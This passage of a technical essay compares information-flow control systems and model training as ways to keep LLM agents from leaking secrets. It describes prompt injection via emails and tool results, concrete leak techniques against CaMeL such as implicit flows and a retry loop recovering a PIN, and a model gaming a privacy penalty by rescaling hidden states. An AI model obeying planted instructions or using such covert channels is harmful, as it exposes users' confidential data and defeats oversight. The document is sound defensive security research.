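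Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components from a real model, so they made a substitute for P₋ by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable. They sampled text from this version and fed it to the ordinary chat model. The chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences, which was close to the prediction.

The theorem covers only behaviour that some component of the model produces persistently, so it is narrower than the common summary, "any behaviour with some probability can be prompted out". A sampling model gives every text some probability, and a PIN that could turn up by a fluke does not imply a component that persistently discloses PINs. The experiments covered agreeableness and views on immigration, not secrecy. The theorem is also about bad sentences, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that leaks its PIN by leaving it out of random lists. Wolf and colleagues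 recommend controlling the model while it runs, for example by steering its internal activity. They don't conclude that the safeguard belongs in the surrounding code. The theorem does support the more modest claim that rarity in testing is a poor basis for a guarantee.

### Following one email

The usual alternative is taint tracking. Software attaches labels to data, copies them to everything computed from it, and checks them before anything leaves the system. Taint tracking is one form of information-flow control, the practice of labelling data and restricting where it may go.

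In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered messages in an inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco has also written. He is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet.

1. The software labels each email with the people who may read it. Priya's email gets {Alex, Priya} and Marco's gets {Alex, Marco}.
2. It combines labels when it combines data. Only people who could read both emails may read something based on both, so the combined label, called the join, is the intersection {Alex}.
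3. The model reads both emails and drafts an answer to Marco. The software can't tell which parts of the context influenced the draft, so it gives the whole draft the join of everything in the context, {Alex}. It does this even if the draft says only "Thanks, I'll reply next week".
4. The model asks to send the draft to Marco. Before the email tool runs, the policy code compares the recipient with the label. Marco isn't in {Alex}, so the code blocks the email or asks Alex.

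If Priya had copied Marco in, the join would be {Alex, Marco} and the answer could go out without anyone's approval.

The check gives the same result whether the model misunderstood the task or obeyed an order hidden in Marco's email. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, note that checking the recipient doesn't prevent prompt injection but limits the damage, because a hijacked agent can send data only to people entitled to it. To prevent the hijacking itself, they add a trust label. Anything derived even partly from an untrusted input is labelled untrusted, and the policy code blocks any consequential action that results from an untrusted context.

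In this basic form, the label on a conversation can only get stricter. Once the agent has read both emails, it can write only to Alex for the rest of the conversation, whatever the subject.

### FIDES and explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent system that can hide tool results from the model. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a later tool call. Just before the call runs, FIDES replaces the name with the data and checks the data's own label.

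Suppose a user wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The main model calls the email tool and gets back only the name of a variable that holds the emails. It then calls a separate model, which has no tools, to summarize the variable's contents, and the summary is stored in a second variable. The main model puts the second variable's name in the body of a message. It has chosen every action without reading the emails. An agent like this could also answer Marco, because the separate model could draft the reply from Marco's email alone, and the draft's label would be {Alex, Marco}.

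Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent loop, but for confidential data FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which is weaker. Let *g* be the effect on stored data of the exact sequence of operations that the agent carried out. Explicit secrecy requires that if two sets of data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, differ only in their secrets, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) agree in everything the observer can see.

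Explicit secrecy does not test whether the agent would have chosen the same operations if the secret had been different. Suppose an agent looks up the PIN 42, then fetches page 4 of a public website and then page 2. Neither request contains the PIN, and repeating the same two requests with a different PIN in storage changes nothing visible. Explicit secrecy therefore holds, but the website's operator can still read the PIN from the server log. This is an implicit flow, in which the agent's choice of actions reveals the information.

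Costa and colleagues accept this gap deliberately. They argue that full noninterference would be "too restrictive" because in practice it would bar the agent from any publicly visible action after any tool call that might read a secret. They expect implicit flows to reveal only limited information, and point out that TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for Android phones, makes the same compromise. Garby and colleagues are more concerned. They say that data easily turns into instructions in agent systems, and that someone who wants to leak information through the choice of actions can do it efficiently. The risk depends largely on whether someone is trying to leak the secret, since an honest agent's choices may reveal little by accident. FIDES makes deliberate signalling harder for outsiders by hiding their text from the main model, but it has no comparable defence against signalling by the model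 itself.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings (an office, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack), where attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, after the researchers manually reviewed the benchmark's reported successes and discounted those it had misjudged. FIDES could still complete more tasks than the basic agent under the checks, except in the travel setting. On banking tasks, the checks cut the basic agent's success rate from 98.8% to 37.5%, while FIDES still completed 52.5%. On travel tasks, the checks barely affected the basic agent because many travel tools are safe to use with untrusted data in the context, and GPT-4o was clumsy with the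 variables FIDES uses.

These results provide little evidence about secrecy. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks better than labels in a real deployment would. They also created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data.

### CaMeL and two leaks

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading more strictly. As Garby and colleagues describe it, a privileged model writes a program for the task without seeing any untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels. The plan is already written when the quarantined model reads an email, so an instruction hidden in the email can't change it.

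Garby and colleagues found two ways to leak a secret despite CaMeL's tracking. One, known to computer scientists since the 1970s, uses a branch that the program doesn't take. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a customer's bank balance is above some threshold. If the program sends an email directly inside a test of the balance, CaMeL blocks the email, because sending it depends on a secret. But the program can instead set a public variable to "rich", change it to "not rich" only if the balance is low, and then send the email if the variable is still "rich". When the balance is high, the program skips the change. CaMeL updates a label only when an assignment runs, so the variable keeps its public label and the email goes out. The attacker learns the answer from whether the email arrives.

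The other leak is in the code around the interpreter. When an attempt fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the label tracking tries again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. Most guarantees of this kind tolerate one such bit per run. But the loop can test the secret against a new threshold each time, and each attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on earlier outcomes. Seven attempts are enough to find a two-digit PIN. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers knew about the loop and censor the error messages that pass through it, but without a formal guarantee.

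When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its checks on, no attack succeeded in any completed run. But the researchers also studied CaMeL's interpreter and found two ways around the system's tracking.

### LLMbda and its theorem

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, so that the whole agent, including its retries, runs inside the tracked code. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Sending a message raises the conversation's label to the join of its old label and the labels of everything in the message, however deeply nested. The model's response and anything computed from it get at least the conversation's label. If the response is a program, it runs under that label too. An agent can also fork a conversation to work in a temporary copy, or clear it to empty the context.

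The interpreter also prevents a secret from leaking through a branch that the agent doesn't take. Suppose an agent tells the model, in a public conversation, to remember that *x* is false and then, only if a secret is true, tells it that *x* is true. The interpreter stops the run before the second message because whether the public conversation changes would depend on the secret. Raising the conversation's label at that point wouldn't prevent the leak, because in a run where the secret is false, the agent would never reach that line and the conversation would stay public.

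Garby and colleagues' main theorem is that every program in the language satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. If two starting points differ only in data the observer may not see, the observer's view has the same distribution in both cases, except for what the observer could learn from runs that never finish. They proved this in Lean, where a computer checks every step. They also proved that their interpreter, the same program that calls the model, implements the rules correctly.

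The proof compares each real run with an imaginary one that skips a computation as soon as its label becomes secret and substitutes a dummy value. The imaginary run never uses the secret, so its results have the same distribution for both starting points. It also produces every visible result at least as often as the real run, since it can't get stuck in the parts it skips. It therefore provides the common upper bound the definition requires.

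This argument holds for any model, meaning any function that takes a conversation and returns probabilities for the next response. If the conversation is public, its text is the same for both secrets, so even a hostile model must return the same probabilities. If the conversation contains the secret, the response may depend on the secret in any way, but the response is labeled secret and the observer never sees it.

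In the PIN case, LLMbda would not let an assistant with the PIN in its context send the stranger a list of random numbers. The assistant would have to fork the conversation, clear the copy and generate the list there. LLMbda lets the observer see only output from contexts that the secret never reached, but a model's output can still depend on a secret in its context. Developers who rely on training are attempting something harder, because they want the model to hold the PIN and still answer the stranger as if it didn't.

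To test whether an agent could work under such rules, Garby and colleagues wrote one called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori's model writes a plan, tests it in a simulated bank until it works, and only then runs it on the real data. Error messages caused by real data never reach the model, so retries can't leak that data.

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that no sensible plan for the task would call, so planning before reading was enough to stop the attack. Both successful attacks were on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and Randori's plan contained a command to treat the file as trusted. Removing that command stops the attack but also prevents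 the agent from paying a legitimate bill.

Randori completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 with its checks off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL's completed runs fell from 34 to 18 when the checks were turned on. But the suite has only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may account for part of its advantage.

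### What the proofs take for granted

Garby and colleagues rely on the developer of the tools to label each source correctly and to put a check in front of every sensitive action. If the developer forgets that a prescription can reveal a diagnosis and labels it public, the software will let it through. The theorems will still hold, because they don't cover whether the labels are correct.

The tracking must also cover everything the agent uses. Garby and colleagues noticed that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. Microsoft has added experimental information-flow control to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but it covers only selected tools from one server. For other tools, Microsoft's engineers suggest guessing cautious labels from the tools' existing descriptions, for instance treating anything from the open web as untrusted.

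Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, try to remove the boundary between tracked and untracked code. In their system, ELBA, developers write the entire application in Haskell, a programming language whose types can restrict what a program does. The model has to write Haskell too, and a type checker checks each program before it runs and rejects any that breaks the rules. The retry logic is also written in Haskell and is subject to the same restrictions, which addresses the weakness that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's loop. For secrecy, ELBA uses LIO, a Haskell library for tracking information flow that other researchers had already proved sound.

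Some information escapes through channels that the proofs don't describe. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets. The LLMbda theorem assumes that a response depends only on the current conversation, so it would fail if the model's provider carried information over from another conversation. It also treats the model as fixed, so it does not cover secrets that the model learned in training.

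Runs that never finish can also leak information. Garby and colleagues prevent the agent's own retry loop from collecting one bit per attempt, but a stranger who notices stalled requests and keeps trying can still collect bits this way, as the Python loop did in CaMeL. Preventing this takes additional measures, such as limiting the number of attempts or making blocked requests look like ordinary ones.

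### Blocked work and long-running agents

The most visible drawback of tracking is over-tainting, where the software treats harmless output as secret or untrusted because of something else in the context. This gets worse the longer an agent runs, because more sources contribute to its labels. Some tasks fail even when the tracking is correct, because they require a flow that the policy forbids, such as paying whatever amount an outsider's file specifies.

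*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) studies agents that remember results from one request to the next. In its example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday its owner tells it to pay. If an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, the payment can go to the wrong account. SPA stores each result with its labels, and when it plans a later task, it shows the model a description of the stored item but not the contents. The model writes one complete plan per request. SPA then checks both sides of every branch before running anything, so a branch that the program later skips can't hide a flow. If the plan fails the check, SPA abandons the request without asking the model for another plan, so an attacker can't use repeated rejections to extract information or work towards a plan that passes.

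About half of SPA's trials on single requests ended in a rejected plan, mostly because the plan used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. The table gives the share of tasks completed in four of these projects. The rows use different models, tasks and policies, so the results are comparable only within a row.

| Agent and tasks | Tested by | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
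| Basic agent, Slack | Costa and colleagues | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, Slack | Costa and colleagues | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, banking | Garby and colleagues | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| SPA, single requests | Girrens and Wang | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, linked requests | Girrens and Wang | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| ELBA with Opus 4.7, Slack, under simulated attack | Zhou and colleagues | 71.2% | 47.8% |

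AgentDojo's results make it hard to tell how much security the agent gains in exchange for this lost work. On single requests, planning before reading had already stopped nearly all attacks, so SPA's checks only reduced the success rate from 0.4% to zero. Zhou and colleagues found that recent models resisted all 105 Slack attacks with no policies in force. They therefore simulated a worse case by changing ELBA so that any part of the agent that read an attacker's instructions received those instructions as its task. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This tests outside enforcement better than ordinary benchmark attacks do, because it removes the model's own resistance and leaves only the code to stop the attack.

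Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, argue that a long-running agent needs a way to continue after the software blocks it. They prove that reading more data never resolves a block caused by an unauthorized recipient or insufficient trust, because it can only shrink the set of permitted readers or lower the trust. APPA therefore tells the agent whether it needs to complete an earlier step, get approval for this exact action, or run the data through an approved filter. The agent can also read risky material in a disposable branch, which starts with a copy of the conversation. The branch may return only a value of a kind fixed in advance, such as yes or no. If the developers' policy accepts that value, the main conversation keeps its old label.

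APPA also checks a tool call against the label that the conversation would have after the call. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. If a tool fetches a confidential ledger and emails it to someone, a check of the current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet.

In tests with three models, APPA's agents completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, the model and the instructions, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On a set of office tasks that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote themselves, one model's completion rate fell to 35% when they removed the suggested remedies and to 57% when they removed the branches. APPA's guarantee is weaker than LLMbda's. It assumes that developers have described every tool accurately, and it does not cover timing. Kravchenko and colleagues say it is not general noninterference, since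 an approved exception may release information about a secret. They guarantee only that someone with the authority to approve the exception did so and that the log records the approval.

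## The case for training the model to keep secrets

An agent that tracks labels can't answer Marco, even to thank him, once it has read Priya's sales figures. A human assistant who had read both emails would answer Marco and leave the figures out. Supporters of training want the model to use the same judgment. At minimum, they claim that training can make disclosure rare enough for most uses while blocking little useful work. A stronger claim is that developers could train a model until its answers to outsiders don't depend on the secret at all.

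### Judging what a task needs

Whether an agent should share a fact often depends on the task as well as the recipient. An agent that books a venue for a party has to give the date and the number of guests, but the venue doesn't need the owner's medical history. An agent that books a doctor's appointment may well need to share that history. Developers could label every combination of fact, recipient and purpose, but they would have to think of the combinations in advance. A language model can decide whether to share a fact after reading the request. It may also infer that an insulin prescription reveals a diabetes diagnosis, even if a developer missed this and labelled the prescription public.

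Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained small open models to make this kind of decision. Contextual integrity is the idea that information should be shared only as the norms of its setting allow. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), includes the study and describes the method in detail.

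GPT-4 wrote the 729 examples. Each contains a task and a set of facts about the user, some of which the task requires and some of which would be inappropriate to share. The facts are mixed together under neutral names, so the model can't tell from the format which are which. GPT-4 also picked out keywords from both kinds of fact. During training, the model reasons first and then writes its answer in a marked space, where a program searches for the keywords and computes

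reward = (share of required keywords present) − (share of restricted keywords present).

An answer scores zero if it says nothing useful or copies out everything the assistant knows, so neither shortcut is rewarded. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The model writes several answers to each task, and the training update favours those that score above the group's average.

On held-out tasks of the same kind, the share of answers containing no restricted keywords rose from 46.9% to 75.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 38.8% to 89.1% for Mistral-7B. The share containing every required keyword rose for four of the six models and fell by about three percentage points or less for the other two.

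The more demanding test was PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark with longer contexts and detailed tool use. Models that refuse everything look safe, so the table counts leaks only among answers that a judge model, GPT-4o, rated helpful. The middle column shows the effect of a prompt that tells the model to consider whether each fact is appropriate to share.

| Model | Original | With the reasoning prompt | After training |
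|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 46.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 45.7% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9% | 31.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.2% | 44.4% | 34.4% |

Training cut leakage by roughly a quarter to two-fifths and barely changed average helpfulness. This is good evidence that training loses less work than outside enforcement, since label checks stopped a third or more of the tasks in many tests. But about three in ten helpful answers still leaked something, so the result is weak evidence that training makes disclosure rare. Larger models leak less to begin with. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2025, the prompt alone cut leakage from 35.9% to 25.4%.

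The reward is also cruder than the judgment it is supposed to teach. If a task has five required keywords and five restricted ones, leaking a diagnosis lowers the reward as much as forgetting the number of guests. Lan notes that developers can change the weights, and that a trained reward model might catch what keywords miss. The program also doesn't search the model's reasoning, so the model can write restricted facts there without penalty, which is a problem if an outsider can see the reasoning. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers* by training models to follow instructions in their reasoning as well as in their final answers.

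PrivacyLens may also understate the problem. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, researchers found substantially higher risks when they turned fixed privacy benchmarks into live interactions between agents.

### What the laboratories report

An outsider who can't get a secret by asking may plant an instruction in a web page or an email that tells the agent to disclose it. Developers train against this with the instruction hierarchy, which gives text from tools the lowest priority. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a newer version of the trained attacker, which improves through self-play against models that learn to resist it. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used robustness tests.

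The most recent failure rates are low. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's results from October 2026. A direct attack comes from the person talking to the model, and an indirect one is hidden in material that the agent reads. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, including a test by the security firm Gray Swan that the previous model, Opus 4.8, had failed 5.5% of the time. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for an older model, Opus 4.6.

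| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct attacks | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 0% in 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% at the first attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |

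The laboratories have since released newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card of September 2026, notes a further improvement in resisting indirect attacks. The security company PromptArmor knows of no benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon other than its own *FrontierBreach*, which tests attacks on agents that do office work.

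These numbers support the modest claim better than the small models' results do, but they count an attack as successful when the agent obeys a planted order, whether or not the order concerns a secret. An agent that tells a venue about its owner's illness without any prompting does not count as a failure. Training also doesn't account for all of the resistance, because some products add filters. With safeguards on, the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 78.6% to 57.1%.

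A low violation rate per task can still add up over many tasks. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), a post on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, quotes a study of GPT-5, a model from 2025. Its privacy violations rose from 0.1% with one task to 9.6% with 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. If each task had carried an independent 0.1% risk, the rate would have reached only 3.9% after 40 tasks. For Opus 4.6, the risk grew more slowly than it would have if attempts were independent. An attack that works 17.8% of the time would then almost certainly have succeeded within 200 tries, but about a fifth of the attacks never did. The long-run risk therefore has to be measured, because it isn't safe to calculate it from the rate for a single attempt.

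### Training for independence

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave the difficulty that refusal training started with, which is that the grader looks at one answer at a time. A developer could replace the grader with a comparison. Take two contexts that are identical except that one holds the secret *s* and the other holds *t*, and let *m* be a message from an outsider. The developer would then choose the model's weights, θ, to minimize

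*L*(θ) = *L*_task(θ) + λ × E[ KL( *P*_θ(· | *s*, *m*) ‖ *P*_θ(· | *t*, *m*) ) ].

*L*_task measures how badly the model does its ordinary work, which includes using the PIN when its owner asks. E is an average over the secrets and messages used in training, and λ sets how much weight independence gets. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log( *P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*) ),

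which is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If the divergence were zero for every pair of secrets and every strategy an outsider might follow, the model would satisfy probabilistic noninterference.

Nobody could sum over all possible replies, but there is no need to. The divergence between two distributions over replies equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over replies that the model writes with the first secret. One training step could look like this:

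1. The developer makes two copies of a memory file, with PIN 42 in one and PIN 17 in the other.
2. The model answers a stranger's message with the first copy in its context.
3. Software runs that same answer through the model again with each copy in turn, and records the next-token probabilities at every position.
4. It computes the divergence at each position and adds the results together.
5. The update reduces this sum, while the task term keeps the answers useful.

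For the assistant that never includes its PIN in random lists, the divergence is infinite, because each PIN rules out a number that the other allows. An assistant that avoids its PIN half the time has a divergence of about 0.0035 per number, and one that draws evenly from all 100 numbers has zero divergence. If the penalty includes tool calls, which the model also writes as text, it covers implicit flows too, so it would penalize the agent that fetches page 4 and then page 2.

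The strongest argument for training is that the model could answer the stranger without the cleared context that LLMbda requires. But the developer would have to stop rewarding the model for never writing the PIN, because the two goals conflict when the secret is short.

### Known sets of secrets and free text

Fairoze and colleagues reach a similar idea by studying attacks. They write that a defence would need to keep the model's output distribution nearly the same whatever the protected value is, and that this depends mainly on calibration during training, which filters can't replace. If the set of possible secrets is small and well defined, they suggest forcing the model to write every value equally often. There are only 100 two-digit PINs, so a developer could train on every one, and even on all 4,950 pairs. Even with equal frequencies, other features of the output, such as the length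 of the reply, could still reveal information about the secret.

Fairoze and colleagues don't know how to do this for secrets in free text. The developer has no list of every string the model should be indifferent to. If a memory file mentions a pregnancy, it isn't obvious what should replace it for the comparison, or which other sentences must also change. They mention the hope that training on enough secrets would generalize to new ones, but leave it for further work.

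The developer could avoid needing a list of alternative secrets by deleting the secret, instead of replacing it with another, and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the output with any secret is within statistical distance δ of the output without it, then the outputs for any two secrets are within 2δ of each other. A person or a program still has to find every passage that gives the secret away, and the developer still can't show that the bound holds for secrets outside the training data.

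No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model on this objective for secrets in its context. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) describes the same kind of comparison with the opposite aim. It alters the logic of a model's written reasoning and penalizes the model if the distribution of its final answer does *not* change. Developers can therefore build a comparison of two output distributions into training.

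*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a secret without stating it. The researchers built them to test whether an audit could recover the secrets. One model receives an encoded instruction that restricts how it may answer, and learns to obey the instruction but never reveal it. This model has learned to withhold its secret, but its answers still depend on the secret by design.

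A model can satisfy a training penalty without hiding the information the penalty was meant to protect. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports four failed attempts to use training penalties to stop an attacker from recovering private text from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. In one case, the model satisfied the penalty by stretching some of these numbers and adjusting its last layer to compensate. Its outputs stayed the same, and an attacker who corrected for the scaling could read as much as before. A penalty on the outputs would not have this loophole, because rescaling leaves the outputs unchanged and so would not reduce the penalty. But the penalty would still apply only to the secrets and messages that the developer tried.

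The penalty would also have to become extremely small. By Pinsker's inequality, the statistical distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between them. A divergence of 0.0002 therefore guarantees a distance of at most 0.01. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 10⁻⁸ this way would require a divergence of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. That is about the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, and language models usually run at much lower precision.

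### What a clean test can certify

Suppose a model discloses its secret with probability *p* each time someone makes a certain kind of request. The chance of no disclosure in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who sees no disclosures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

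Fairoze and colleagues made 160 direct requests, all unsuccessful, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 1.9%. But they spread those requests over eight models, and if each model received 20, the limit for any single model is about 14%. For Opus 5, the 129 clean browser scenarios give a limit of 2.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million clean attempts.

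The limit holds only for attempts drawn from the same source as the ones in the test. An outsider chooses requests deliberately and needs only one that works. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent that resisted every attack in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher then tried a differently designed attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. The original result was correct for the attacks tested, but it didn't apply to the new one. Tests with many independent attackers reduce this problem, though they still cover only the attacks that those people think of. For example, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition for indirect prompt injection with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and from government institutes in Britain and the United States.

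A clean test of this kind also doesn't measure what the model gives away while refusing. An attacker trained to guess the secret from harmless answers gives only a lower limit on that leakage. When Fairoze and colleagues let their attacker choose each request based on the digits it had already recovered, the share of four-digit secrets it got completely right on Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 44% to 82%, with no change to the model. The first figure was therefore only about half the leakage they eventually found, and the second may be too low as well.

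Training a model against an attacker has the same weakness. Ideally, the developer would minimize the *largest* divergence over all secrets and messages, but training removes only the bad cases that the attacker finds. When the attacker finds no more, the model's output may have become independent of the secret, or the attacker may have missed the remaining cases.

Unlike outside testers, developers can read the model's probabilities directly. For a given message and beginning of a reply, they can therefore compute the divergence at the next token without sampling error. But there are far too many possible messages and replies to check them all.

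### From a tendency to a guarantee

Testing could go further in some settings. For example, an assistant might let strangers choose from 50 fixed requests and reply with one of ten fixed answers. With 100 possible PINs, a developer could compute all 5,000 answer distributions. If each request had the same distribution for every PIN, this version of the model would satisfy noninterference in that setting, apart from rounding, provided nothing else in the context changed. Most of the security would then come from the narrow interface, which is a control outside the model.

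To guarantee secrecy in open conversation, the developer would need to prove a bound on how much any change in the secret could alter the output, and that bound would have to hold for every possible message. Training might make such a bound easier to prove, but a low training penalty does not prove it.

Measurement works better for ordinary use by an honest owner. If future emails resemble those in the test and nobody is trying to extract secrets, the 3/*n* rule gives useful information about how often the agent will say too much. A company could compare that rate with how often its employees make similar mistakes and reasonably decide to accept it.

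Supporters of training can also reply that it would be odd to demand a guarantee from a language model when deployed security often relies on a low failure rate instead. A thief who steals a bank card and gets three guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and banks accept that risk. Much of cryptography also lacks a guarantee, because it depends on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

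This is a fair reply to anyone who insists on zero risk, but the two rates are established differently. The bank knows how it chose the PIN and limits the number of guesses, so its figure holds whatever strategy the thief uses. The model's figure holds only for the attacks that testers tried and the version they tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, and by November 11 Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing its successor's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Each new version needs its own tests, while an attacker who finds a method that works on the current version can use it immediately.

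## The case for controlled release instead of noninterference

Marco emails Alex's assistant to ask for an hour next week. The assistant reads Alex's calendar and offers Thursday at three, so Marco learns that Alex is free then. Alex gave the assistant the calendar so that its answers would depend on what the calendar contained. Under noninterference, the assistant would have to offer the same times with the same probabilities whatever the calendar contained, and it would soon book over Alex's other appointments.

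Supporters of controlled release consider noninterference the wrong specification for secrets that an agent has to use. They would specify what the agent may reveal, to whom and under what conditions, and require it to reveal nothing else. Computer scientists call this kind of deliberate release declassification, and they studied it long before language models because ordinary programs have the same problem. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, give the example of a login program. Even a failed attempt reveals that the guess was wrong, so noninterference rejects every program that checks passwords. It also rejects a program that publishes the average salary from a confidential database.

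### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what information the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when.

To specify what a program may release, the author can choose a function *g* that computes the permitted information from the secret. Any two secrets with the same value of *g* must then look the same to the observer. For a model that samples its output, this becomes

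if *g*(*s*) = *g*(*t*), then *P*(*y* | *s*, *m*) = *P*(*y* | *t*, *m*) for all *m* and *y*.

If *g* is constant, the condition is ordinary probabilistic noninterference. If *g* returns the whole secret, the condition allows any disclosure. For Alex's calendar, *g* could be the first free hour next week. The agent would then have to give the same replies with the same probabilities for any two calendars with the same first free hour.

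Delimited release applies this idea to programs. The programmer marks certain expressions as escape hatches, which together serve as *g*. An expression can include public values, so a policy can make a document's release depend on whether the buyer has paid enough.

Delimited release ignores how hard it is to recover the secret from the released value. Suppose a programmer marks the hash of a password as an escape hatch. A hash is a scrambled version from which the password is hard to recover. If no two passwords have the same hash, two secrets with equal hashes are the same secret, so the condition requires nothing and even a program that prints the password would pass. Sabelfeld and Sands propose that a permitted release should never mask another leak, and they list delimited release among the definitions that fail this test.

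Who controls a release matters because an attacker may be able to steer it. Suppose a shop's policy releases at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number. Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification, which rules this out by requiring that an attacker who interferes with the system learn no more than one who only watches. If Marco's email contains a hidden instruction to add the reason for each busy hour, that instruction must not change what the assistant reveals.

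Taken literally, this would also stop Marco from asking whether Alex is free on Thursday, because his question determines what he learns. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a relaxed form, qualified robustness, which gives the attacker limited influence over the release. A scheduling assistant needs something like it, with a list of questions outsiders may ask.

A rule about where release happens might require every secret to pass through one component that checks it before release. A rule about when release happens might allow a software key to go out only after the buyer's payment arrives. An agent's policy usually needs to combine several such rules, because a limit on what it may reveal offers little protection if an attacker can choose a different part of the secret each time.

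### Why a PIN checker needs a budget

Suppose an assistant holds a four-digit PIN and answers only one question from callers, which is whether a given guess is correct. If all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, the caller starts with log₂ 10,000 = 13.29 bits of uncertainty. The average information from one answer is

(1/10,000) × log₂ 10,000 + (9,999/10,000) × log₂(10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits.

After *k* different guesses, with *k* below 10,000, the average total is

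*I*(*k*) = log₂ 10,000 − (1 − *k*/10,000) × log₂(10,000 − *k*).

| Guesses | Chance that one was right | Average information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.0044 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.47 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 7.14 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 13.29 |

A policy that lets a caller ask this question without limit therefore lets the caller learn the whole PIN. Sabelfeld and Sands note that permission to test a secret for equality can reveal as much as permission to read it, only more slowly. The release rule needs a limit, which is better set in guesses than in average bits leaked, because a small average hides the rare case in which the caller learns the whole PIN.

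The three-guess limit must apply to each PIN rather than each conversation. Otherwise, a caller could get three more guesses by starting a new conversation. Callers who might share their answers must also share one limit. Ordinary code can easily count guesses this way, whereas a model has access to earlier guesses only if the software puts them in its context.

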